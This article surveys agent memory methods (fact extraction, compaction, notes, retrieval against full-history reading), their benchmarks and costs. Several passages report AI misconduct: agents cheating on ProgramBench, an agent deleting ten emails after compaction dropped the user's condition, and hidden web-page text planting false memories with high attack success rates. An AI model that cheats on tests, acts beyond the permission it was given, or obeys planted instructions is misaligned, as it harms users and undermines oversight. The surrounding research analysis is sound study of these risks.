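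Systems such as Mem0 instead use a language model to extract short facts from the conversation, each written to make sense on its own. The prompt in *MemCode* (2026) tells the model to ignore greetings, replace pronouns with names, turn "yesterday" into a date and combine fragments. "He couldn't hear a thing there last month" might become "In May 2026, Ana's grandfather couldn't hear anything at the Korean restaurant". The system then adds new facts to the store and updates those that have changed. After every 50 new facts, the system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) also merges similar ones if their dates fall within seven days of each other.

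Extracted facts are easier to match to a query than long conversations are, but *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) warns that extraction permanently discards fine detail unless the system also keeps the original text. The system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), for example, extracts only two to five facts per conversation. The extraction prompt also affects what is lost. Instructions for Mem0 reprinted in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) call for stories about identity, family planning, hobbies, self-care, careers and milestones. A detail such as a grandfather's hearing aid doesn't fit well under any of these, so a capable model that follows the instructions closely might still leave it out.

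An agent can also keep its own notes in ordinary files, as Claude did in the Pokémon runs. It decides what to write down as it works, when to correct or reorganise the files, and when to reread them. This method gives the model the most control, so a better model would probably improve it the most. The agent typically loses information that didn't seem worth writing down at the time, such as why it rejected an option.

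The remaining method is to save every message unchanged and search the log later. The agent in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) searches old chats by keyword, sets aside whole conversations that might be relevant and then searches again. The paper reports that this rivals structured memory. Saving every message loses nothing, but a search for "quiet restaurants" may not find a message that says "couldn't hear a thing". Du calls storing everything verbatim "almost always wrong", because small talk and repeated confirmations make searches less precise. Du adds that the right amount of filtering depends on how serious a miss would be.

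### What compaction loses

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured reading and summarising separately. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 invented facts about how strongly compounds bind to their targets, enough to fill 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. It answered 99–100% of the questions correctly at every size and did no worse on facts in the middle. Zahn and Chana think the task was easier than the one in *Lost in the Middle* because each question named an exact compound and target and had only one right answer.

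They then had Claude compress 2,000 of these facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%. The 60% loss is not a reliable estimate, because a summary of that length that covered 40% of the facts would have fewer than four characters for each. In another of the paper's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly after much milder compression, to a fifth of the original length.

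Zahn and Chana conclude that no improvement in models can solve the problem. That is true of thousands of arbitrary numbers, which nobody can summarise, but most conversations contain a lot that a good summariser can safely drop. In their own comparison, with facts compressed to half their length, Claude Opus answered 80% of the questions, Sonnet 4.5 25% and GPT-5.4 none. At a twentieth of the length, no model answered more than 5%. The scores are noisy (GPT-5.4 did better at a fifth of the length than at half), but they suggest that the choice of model matters when the summary is long enough to give the model some choice about what to keep.

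In their other main experiment, which is closer to real work, they placed 20 decisions in an 88-turn conversation about a software project. Each was mentioned once in passing, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three. After one summary, 91% of the decisions survived. This fell to 62% when that summary was itself summarised, and to 46% after a third round. The model didn't indicate that anything was missing and went back to the usual defaults. The text also became shorter with each round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

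Salle and colleagues tested compaction on much longer jobs, using an open-source coding harness set to compact at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at the higher settings but only 0.38 at the lowest.

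Although the scores held steady, the summaries lost more and more of the task's rules. ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs, sets three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model was instructed to keep constraints. The agents could reread their code on disk and carry on, but the rules existed only in the context window. But the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction, so forgotten rules can't explain why they began.

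In 44 real coding sessions, 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. Compaction lost 6% of instructions about what to build, compared with about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The summary omits that condition, and the agent deletes ten emails. On one of the paper's test sets, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived.

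Whether a job can continue after compaction depends on where its progress is stored. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway through, had one of twelve models summarise the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average. The table gives the averages for search and coding tasks, and for coding runs that continued from the saved files without a summary.

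| Progress at compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context window, whereas a coding agent's work is saved in files, so a late summary has more to preserve for a search agent. When a summary omitted something critical, failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat earlier work. The test may overstate the harm, because the agent got only as many steps as the original successful run had left. In normal use, an agent could often repeat a search and still finish.

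### Whether stronger models summarise better

Chen and colleagues' results give some support to the assumption that better models lose less context. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, and 68.5% of tasks were completed using them. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 65.5%, against 51.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer GLM and Qwen models also beat older ones. In Salle and colleagues' tests, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three ProgramBench rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

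In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) found no such advantage for more capable models. They asked models to halve the length of 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for AI agents, while keeping every safety rule word for word. Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the rules, the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano kept 52%, and Opus 4.7 kept 45%. After five rounds of shortening, Sonnet had kept 10%. Before scoring, the researchers cut off any text beyond the length limit, so a model could also lose rules by writing too much.

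The purpose of the summary may explain part of the disagreement. A model that understands a task better can better judge what the next steps require, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. But an agent can take the next step without a rule such as "stay off the internet", so a summary written to help it continue the task may omit the rule, whichever model writes it. Salle and colleagues suspect that this is why rules disappear first.

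Zerhoudi and colleagues propose classifying each line before any compaction and copying the safety rules unchanged. Of the rules that the classifier recognised, this preserved all of them when the text was compacted to half its length and 80% at a tenth. GPT-5.4 mini recognised every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". This rose to 90% when the researchers had it judge whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. A more capable model could help here, since this judgement requires understanding what could go wrong.

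### Notes and a searchable history

Alongside GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored almost perfectly on MRCR, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to handle a full context window. OpenAI says it did so because summaries can drop useful details, such as what was wrong with an earlier repair or how part of the program works. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, without repeatedly condensing them into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that its notes missed. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

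So a model that could find almost anything in its context window still needed a way to recover information that was no longer there. The design combines two of the methods above. Notes keep the details that seem important readily available, and the log keeps the rest. But OpenAI published no comparison of Codex with and without the feature, so we can't tell from the announcement how much information compaction was losing or how much the feature recovers.

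The benefit may be small. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not measurably improve any model's results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These were older models, though, and Astra may be better at realising when to look something up.

Anthropic reports that access to persistent files for keeping notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance in the deck-building card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable also reached the final act three times as often. If the result is typical, better models make an external store more valuable, contrary to the prediction that they will make it unnecessary.

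The published ratio is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the number of games played. The ratio would be the same if memory raised Opus's score from 100 to 101 and Fable's from 100 to 103, or if the gains were 20 and 60 points. It also doesn't separate writing good notes from using them well. A test could do this by having each model play with the other's notes. Companies choose which examples to publish, and a single game can't show how often the same result occurs elsewhere. A game's rules stay the same between attempts, so old lessons remain valid, but memories about a user can become outdated when their address, job or diet changes.

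### Outdated, contradictory and planted memories

An outdated memory can look highly relevant. If Ana has moved house, her old address matches a query about where to send a parcel just as well as her new one. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) compared removing outdated memories before anything reaches the model with keeping them in the list but subtracting 0.6 from their ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1. With the subtraction, an old address that scored 1.0 would drop to 0.4 and still rank above a current note that scored 0.3.

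Shu tested both methods on 185 questions with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The error rate was 4.04% with removal and 19.66% with the lower ranking. This rate is the average of two shares: current values missing from the answers and outdated values appearing in them. Nearly all of the difference came from outdated values, which appeared 29% of the time when the software only lowered their ranking and never when it removed them. Both methods recalled current values about equally well (92% with removal and 90% with the lower ranking).

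The dataset's labels told the software which values were outdated, and the model never saw those values, so it could hardly repeat them. Deciding which values are outdated is the harder problem. It also spoiled the test that Shu had originally planned, because the software treated old documents as outdated even when a question was about the past. If Ana asks where she lived in 2024, her old address is the right answer. A store therefore needs to record when each fact was true, and deleting old facts would make some questions impossible to answer.

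Contradictions are harder still when nothing marks either version as outdated. Suppose Ana says in March that she has become vegetarian, and in August asks for the best steak in town. She may have changed her diet or be asking for a friend. If the software wrongly assumes her diet has changed and overwrites the March note, it loses a correct fact. Keeping both notes with their dates lets the model weigh them or ask her. Ai2's tests showed that frontier models are good at reporting the latest of several stated values, but they need the order in which the values were stated. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Su, 2026) points out that summaries can lose this order. A summary can also create a false memory by turning "may be vegetarian" into "is vegetarian". Chen and colleagues found this kind of premature certainty in 57% of the runs that failed early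 and 46% of those that ran out of steps.

Other people can plant memories too. A restaurant's web page might contain hidden text that tells AI assistants to remember the restaurant as the user's favourite. If the software saves that instruction automatically, it can affect every later booking, whereas without a memory the effect normally ends with the session. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites one attack that planted its instructions 98.2% of the time, and another that succeeded 90% of the time by adding five texts per targeted question to a store of millions.

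The risk grows with use. If each contact with outside content has a probability p of leaving a lasting false entry, the chance of at least one after N contacts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, the probability reaches 63% after 1,000 contacts. The formula assumes that the contacts are independent and that nobody detects or deletes the entries. Recording where each memory came from makes entries easier to detect and delete, because the software can then apply different rules to a preference that Ana stated and one that a web page attributed to her.

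### Learning in the weights

All the methods so far leave the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues compare a memory store to a diary, which helps only if its owner consults it, while a lesson someone has absorbed is always available. They argue that an agent with a growing store starts each session with the same underlying skills, and that lasting improvement requires changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

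Their mathematical argument concerns new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a company sells 100 products and has its own rule for pricing any two of them together. That makes 4,950 pairs. A store of worked examples gives the right price for the pairs it contains, and for the others the model has to infer the rule, which it does correctly with probability a. To reach a target accuracy t, the store needs at least this many pairs:

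n ≥ 4,950 × (t − a) / (1 − a)

If a is 60% and the target is 95%, the store needs 4,332 pairs. A model trained on the examples might need far fewer, because the number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is rather than on how many pairs exist.

The argument weakens as models improve. By the formula, the store needs 2,475 pairs if the model infers 90% of the unseen prices correctly, and none at 95%. Xu and colleagues accept this. They cite one study in which storing an agent's lessons in the weights worked better than storing them outside, especially on new types of question, but also studies in which retrieval worked better for adding facts. They have no experiment comparing the two approaches in frontier models with equal computing budgets.

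External stores let people inspect, correct or delete one entry without affecting anything else. Training on new material can make a model lose old skills, and removing a single fact afterwards is hard. A planted memory may also be harder to find in the weights than in an external store, and may affect more users. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping retrieval as the default and adding a separate training process, with records of where each lesson came from, saved versions to return to, and tests that block harmful updates.

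Su trains a small helper model on repeated experience to learn what an agent should consider in a given situation, and leaves the detailed reasoning to a large model. The helper raised the F1 score of a DeepSeek model from 0.789 to 0.868. A restaurant assistant could divide its memory similarly. A user's peanut allergy belongs in the memory store, where the user can see and correct it. The habit of checking for allergies before booking a table is useful for every user and rarely goes out of date, so it is better suited to the model's weights.

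## Reading everything compared with retrieving a part

An assistant that has to book a restaurant can search its notes for anything relevant, or it can reread every past conversation first. Rereading avoids losing details that were never saved in the notes or that the search doesn't find, but it costs more and gives the model a much longer input. Better models could strengthen the case for either approach.

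### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives the same reader the same questions about the same history under three conditions. In the full-context baseline, the model reads the whole history. In the retrieval condition, it reads only what the memory system returns. In the remaining condition, it reads only the passages that contain the answer, as in Chroma's short versions of LongMemEval. If F, R and C are the accuracies in these three conditions, then

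F − R = (C − R) − (C − F)

C − R is the loss from saving and searching, and C − F is the loss from reading a long input. If C is 95%, F is 85% and R is 75%, reading everything leads by 10 points. If a new reader then raises F to 92% and nothing else changes, the lead grows to 17 points. A better reader therefore tends to increase the advantage of reading the full history, unless it also improves the notes and the searches.

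Some published comparisons do not give the full-context baseline the full history. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) includes a baseline that receives the entire dialogue, but *MINDSET* (2026) removes the oldest messages from its "Long Context" baseline until the history fits in 20,000 bytes. That is about 5,000 tokens of English, less than a third of an average conversation in LoCoMo, the paper's main benchmark, so the model never receives most of the history.

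### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test question answering about old conversations, and MemoryArena, which tests performance on tasks that depend on earlier sessions. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives average lengths for the first two.

| Benchmark | Size | Average history |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations, 1,986 questions | About 20,000 tokens |
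| LongMemEval-S | 500 questions, each with its own history | About 103,000 tokens |
| LongMemEval-M | 500 questions, each with its own history | About 1,019,000 tokens |
| MemoryArena | 701 tasks with several steps each | 14,000 to 122,000 tokens, depending on the type of task |

LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) consists of long chats between two people and questions about those chats. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 questions about a single fact, 282 that combine facts, 321 about time and 96 that also need general knowledge. The other 446 are "adversarial" questions with false premises. Researchers usually leave these out, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) explains that they have no labelled answers. *MINDSET* includes them and rewards the model for declining to answer, so its overall score covers a different set of questions.

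Papers report different sizes for LoCoMo. *Hindsight is 20/20* describes 50 conversations averaging about 9,200 tokens, while most others describe ten conversations of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens. At either length, a conversation fills at most about 2% of a million-token window. More than half of the questions usually used ask for a single fact, so the average score can be high even when results on the other questions are poor. For this reason, *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) prioritizes averages that weight the question types equally.

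Researchers also score answers differently. Some count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer, while others ask a language model to judge it. *T-Mem* (2026) follows a common LoCoMo protocol that uses GPT-4o mini as both reader and judge, so its results are weak evidence of how 2026 models would do.

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether an assistant can extract facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, keep track of updates and decline to answer when the history lacks the answer. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *Convomem Benchmark*, note that only 30 of LongMemEval's questions are about preferences, which gives a margin of error of about ±18 points. They also object that its filler conversations come from other datasets, so a system might recognise the relevant conversations by their style. LoCoMo and LongMemEval both mark the evidence for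 their answers, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) notes, so researchers can add the condition with only the correct passages.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use what they remember. Agents buy six products that must work together, plan group trips, answer web-search questions that gain a condition at each step, or follow derivations from mathematics and physics papers. In one shopping task, an agent that has bought a compact soundbar must later choose a television mount that suits it. The success rate is the share of tasks completed, and the progress score is the share of steps completed. A search, mathematics or physics task counts as completed as long as the last step is right.

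MemoryArena's difficulty limits what it can show. No system in He and colleagues' main experiment completed a group trip, so they also report the share of constraints each travel plan met. Physics also has only 20 tasks, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points. Even partial credit can't separate the memory systems on travel when the agent is a small model. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found that every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with Qwen3-8B.

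### Full histories against memory systems

*Beyond the Context Window* compares Mem0 with a full-context baseline, using GPT-5 mini as the reader for both. It also tests GPT-OSS-120B on the full histories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PersonaMem v2, the third benchmark, tests whether an assistant stays consistent with a user's habits and preferences.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini, full history | GPT-5 mini, Mem0 | GPT-OSS-120B, full history |
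|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 92.9 | 57.7 | 81.7 |
| LongMemEval | 82.4 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 69.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 |

With GPT-5 mini, reading everything scored more than 33 points higher than Mem0 on the two benchmarks that test recall of past facts. The gap was much smaller on PersonaMem, where many answers depend on stable traits that fit into short notes. Mem0's errors on LongMemEval often began when it saved the notes. In one case, it saved an interest in "art-themed day trips" but no dates, and the model answered that zero days separated two museum visits instead of seven. A small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote these notes, so a stronger one might have kept more.

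The full-context approach depends heavily on the model reading the history. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B scored 34 points below GPT-5 mini when both read the same histories. A team with a model like GPT-OSS-120B would have done about as well by giving GPT-5 mini a memory system as by having its own model read the full history.

Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce found a similar gap with a much larger set of 75,336 questions. On histories of fewer than 150 conversations, models that read everything scored 70–82% even when the evidence was spread over several messages, while Mem0 scored 30–45%. Mid-priced models did as well as premium ones that cost eight times as much, so above a certain level, a more capable model may improve scores little on questions like these.

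Simple retrieval can also match specialised memory systems. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a test in which an agent using ordinary file operations scored 74% on LoCoMo, matching or beating more elaborate systems. *MemOps* (2026) describes another benchmark on which plain retrieval matched systems that process conversations before storing them. The paper attributes this to current systems discarding useful cues when they save a conversation.

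Different teams can get very different scores for the same memory product. On MemoryArena's search tasks with GPT-5 mini, He and colleagues found that Mem0 succeeded 24% of the time. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0 successes out of 20, then 3 out of 20 after the team limited the size of each entry that Mem0 saved. The team develops MemoryLake, a rival product, but it disclosed both results and the change. With samples this small, part of the difference could be chance.

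In a comparison by its developers, MemoryLake solved 12 of 20 physics tasks, while the full-context baseline solved nine. MemoryLake also led in mathematics and search, but the full-context baseline came first on partial credit in travel and shopping. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test is weak evidence that MemoryLake is better overall. The results suggest that the best approach depends on the task.

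### Whether newer readers change the result

He et al. repeated part of their experiment with a stronger reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares reading the full history with a plain embedding search, which retrieves pieces of the original text instead of extracted facts. All figures are percentages.

| Task and measure | GPT-5 mini, full history | GPT-5 mini, search | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, search |
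|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, steps completed | 58 | 55 | 79 | 55 |
| Travel, constraints met | 52 | 50 | 89 | 42 |
| Web search, tasks completed | 6 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| Mathematics, tasks completed | 21 | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Physics, tasks completed | 50 | 50 | 40 | 63 |

He and colleagues conclude that the stronger reader does not change how the two methods compare. But the full history's lead over retrieval grew from 2–3 points to 24 in shopping and 47 in travel. The formula predicts this when a reader gets better at long inputs but the search still returns incomplete material. In web search, where the histories were longest, retrieval kept its large lead. It also moved ahead in physics, but with only 20 tasks, that could be chance.

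Two of their examples show how each approach can fail. In the soundbar task, a BM25 search returned the rules for matching products but not the record of the soundbar the agent had bought, so the agent chose an incompatible mount. With the full history, it chose correctly. In a travel task, a user wanted a breakfast priced within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch. The agent that read the full history picked a $19 breakfast, while one with a short summary from the memory system Letta found a suitable one for $45. The full history was about 20,000 characters, or 5,000 tokens, which leading models should now handle easily.

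Better memory alone wouldn't fix most of the failures in MemoryArena (He et al.). When MemoryArena gave agents the correct results of earlier steps and short descriptions of how to reach them, success rose by only 5 points in web search and 16 points in mathematics. On travel plans, agents with the full history met 48% of the constraints at the start of a chain of dependent choices but only 15% of those four links along. The agents had the information in their context window, so these errors came from how they used it.

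Results from a newer memory system suggest that Mem0's scores underestimate what retrieval can do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, report 89.2% on LoCoMo and 92.2% on LongMemEval-S using GPT-4.1 mini. When the topic changes, their system makes one model call to turn the whole segment of conversation into notes with names and dates filled in. It can search the original messages as well as the notes.

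LycheeMemory's LongMemEval score is almost ten points higher than GPT-5 mini's score with the full history, and its LoCoMo score is nearly four points lower. These figures come from different studies with different readers, so they can't establish that retrieval now works better than reading the full history. The paper mainly compares LycheeMemory with A-Mem, another memory system. LycheeMemory beats it by more than 20 points and uses up to 7.2 times fewer tokens to build its store. This is a reason to choose LycheeMemory over A-Mem, but it doesn't show that LycheeMemory is better than rereading the history.

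### Three current models with and without memory

Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the benefit of memory varies with the model in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They ran 40 of MemoryArena's shopping tasks, each with six purchases, on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model did every task three times without memory and three times with each of three memory systems: Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext, which turns past sessions into descriptions of reusable skills. This made 1,440 runs in total.

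At each step, the software used the text of the current question to search the memory and gave the model at most three entries. After the model answered, the software saved the question and the answer. The model saw nothing else from earlier steps. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a step counted as completed if its answer scored at least 0.6. The table gives the average percentage of steps completed.

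| Reader | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 23.3 |

Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's progress, gave Opus a smaller gain and did nothing for Gemini. Opus did best without memory, but its gain fell between the other two, so the benefit did not consistently rise or fall with ability. The statistical evidence that the effect depends on the model disappears when GPT-5.5 is excluded. With three models from three companies, the experiment also can't separate general capability from differences in training or style.

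Some of the results are less secure than the table suggests. Every GPT-5.5 run with Hindsight fell back at least once on a simple word-matching search in the researchers' own software, so the 30.3% result doesn't measure Hindsight alone. The gain for Opus with Hindsight is only just statistically significant. Acontext's gain averaged 2.3 percentage points across the three models, which the paper calls significant in its results section but not in its discussion.

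Averaged over all three models, Mem0 raised progress from 23.8% to 31.6%, or about half a purchase more per task. The models completed all six purchases in only 1.4% of runs with Mem0, 0.8% with Hindsight, and none in the other two conditions, so a user who needs all six for a working home cinema would notice little improvement.

Returning more entries didn't lead to more progress. Acontext returned an average of 14.7 entries per run and Mem0 11.4, but the researchers' software classified only 15% of Acontext's entries as used, compared with 84% of Mem0's. These percentages are rough because the software judged use partly by shared words. Acontext may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers cleared its memory before every task, which left it little chance to build up skills.

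The study has no full-context baseline, and Waseem and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a memory system is better than keeping the history in the window. Results from He and colleagues on the same type of task make it doubtful that a memory system is better. GPT-5 mini completed 58% of shopping steps with the full history and 45% with Mem0, though the software and scoring differed from those in Waseem and colleagues' study. The missing baseline would be easy to add, since six questions and answers fit easily in any current model's window.

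### Histories over a million tokens

Some benchmarks now have histories too long for this comparison. LongMemEval-M histories average about 1,019,000 tokens, which exceeds GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000, so the model can't read an average one in one pass. Pakhomov and colleagues' benchmark can go up to three million tokens, and *MemOps* describes another, EverMemBench, that tests memory of group conversations at the million-token scale. When a history exceeds the input limit, a system has to leave out part of it, compress it or read it in parts, however good the model is.

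Pakhomov and colleagues recommend moving away from reading everything long before a history reaches that length, because of cost and delay. They find that this approach works best for the first 30 conversations and remains practical up to about 150, after which most systems need retrieval or a mixture of the two.

### The cost of rereading

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, so rereading a million tokens on each of 100 turns would cost $1,000. Caching, which stores the model's computations for text it has already processed, would reduce the total to $111.50. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to write to the cache and $1 per million to read from it, so the first turn would cost $12.50 and the other 99 would cost $1 each.

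The actual cost is about twice as high, because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for prompts over 272,000 tokens. A million tokens would then cost $2,000 without caching or $223 with it, but that many don't fit in the window. The table therefore uses a history of 900,000 tokens, and compares the cost of 100 turns with the full history to the cost with 5,000 retrieved tokens per turn. The figures for the two cheaper models come from OpenAI's price list.

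| Model | Reread without caching | Reread with caching | Retrieve 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,800 | $201 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $360 | $40 | $1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $18 | $2 | $0.05 |

Even with caching, rereading costs about 40 times as much as retrieval. The table leaves out the cost of answers, which is similar for both, and the cost of writing and searching the notes, though a cheaper model can do some of that writing and searching. But rereading with Luna costs less than retrieval with Astra, so a team that values a complete history over a stronger model can afford to reread everything with Luna.

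Caching helps only if the user returns before the cache expires. Amazon's price list for OpenAI's model describes the charge as a 30-minute cache write. Someone who asks one question a day about 900,000 tokens would therefore pay $22.50 for a new write each day, or $2,250 over 100 days, which is more than rereading the tokens without caching would cost. A personal assistant may well have many users like this, while an agent working continuously on one project gets the full benefit.

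With shorter histories and cheaper models, the savings from retrieval may be too small to justify the errors. *Beyond the Context Window* compares Mem0 with GPT-5 mini rereading a cached history of about 100,000 tokens, and calculates that Mem0 becomes cheaper after roughly ten questions. Before that, the cost of extracting notes outweighs the savings. After 20 questions, Mem0 has cost 7.0 cents and rereading 9.5 cents, a saving of 2.5 cents. At the LongMemEval error rates, the user would get about seven more wrong answers with Mem0 over those 20 questions.

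Retrieval isn't always faster, either. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini took an average of 74 seconds per step with the full history, compared with 90–107 seconds with retrieval and 99–133 seconds with the specialised memory systems. On LoCoMo, however, Mem0's developers reported that their system cut the 95th-percentile response time by 91% compared with using the full history. Designers who need quick answers can tell which approach is faster only by measuring the whole system on their own tasks.

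### Cheaper attention

Part of the cost of a long input is the computer memory that it occupies. For each token, a model stores keys, which attention compares with the current token, and values, which carry the information it then uses. Together these form the KV cache. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) works out its size for Llama 1 65B, a model from 2023 with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. Each key or value has 128 numbers of two bytes each:

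80 × 64 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes per token

A million tokens would need about 2.6 terabytes of memory, far more than fits on one graphics processor. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that needs 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the input, or 890 megabytes for a million tokens. That is about a quarter of what its predecessor needed. The cache is this small because several layers share one set of keys and values, the model stores fewer entries than there are tokens, and most of the stored numbers take only four bits.

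The computation per generated token also rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. The model still has to process new text once before it can answer, and DeepSeek says this still takes a lot of computation. Its new design nearly halves that work by letting most input tokens skip much of the second half of the network.

These changes should make full histories cheaper to use, particularly for users who return after a break. The cache that DeepSeek keeps on disk or in ordinary memory between requests is now about an eighth the size of the previous model's. A provider could therefore keep many more users' histories ready for reuse, or keep each one for longer. Providers may not pass the savings on to users, however, and OpenAI still doubles its price for long prompts.

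Much of the saving in computation comes from selecting only part of the input. In most layers, the model attends to nearby text and to a limited number of entries from the rest of the history. A component called an indexer picks the highest-scoring entries, much as a retriever picks notes from a store. In the second half of the network, later indexers search only among candidates that an earlier one chose, so they can't recover an entry it left out.

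A model that reads the whole history may therefore still miss the allergy because its internal search fails to find it. Unlike most external retrieval, this search is trained together with the reader and runs again for each new token, so a better model can improve both the search and the reading.

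## How far past gains can be extrapolated

Among the best models, general capability only loosely predicts how often a model misses relevant context. This matters to people who design memory layers, because they have to guess how models will behave a year or two from now. Many expect models to overlook far less each year because capability has grown so quickly, but that inference works only if capability predicts miss rates.

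### Overall rank and long-context rank

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks models on an overall Intelligence Index and separately tests them on long inputs. Its *AA-LCR v1.1* tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 leads that test with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. On the overall index in September, however, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second, while Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, ranked fifth among developers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

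Kimi K3 also beat its successor, K3.1 Pro, on AA-LCR. But K3.1 Pro scored 17% to K3's 5.5% on the finance tasks in *Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from Surge AI, a company that writes tests for AI models.

The rankings agree better on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, where models answer questions about long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to September's overall leader, came first with 43.9%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, tied for second with GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-6 Astra, scored no higher.

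General capability separates strong models from weak ones. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of questions about professional documents, models met from 40% (Amazon's Nova 2 Pro) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the requirements. But general capability is a poor guide to which of two leading models will miss less, and designers often have to make that choice.

A model's overall rank also depends on which tests the index includes and how it weights them. On 3 September, Willison reported that the Artificial Analysis index placed GPT-6 Astra level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that models had mastered, added GDP.pdf and a set of long office projects, and changed the weighting. Astra rose to second place, four points ahead of Sol. Because the index now includes a long-document test, part of any correlation between the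 index and that test comes from this overlap.

The same model can also score very differently depending on how much reasoning it does. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at its highest effort setting, where tasks take 19.2 minutes on average, and 43 at its lowest, where they take 3.1 minutes. An assistant that has to reply in seconds won't be running at the setting used to rank the model.

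### Context length and usable length

In mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown by a factor of about 30 per year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. The estimate covers models whose windows were among the ten longest when they were released.

It also estimated how much of the context window each model could use. For each, it calculated the input length at which accuracy would fall to 80% on two tests: Fiction.liveBench, which has questions about stories, and a two-needle version of MRCR. For the top models, this usable length had risen more than 250-fold in nine months.

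| Model | Context window | Usable length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 2,434 |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 million | 876,930 |

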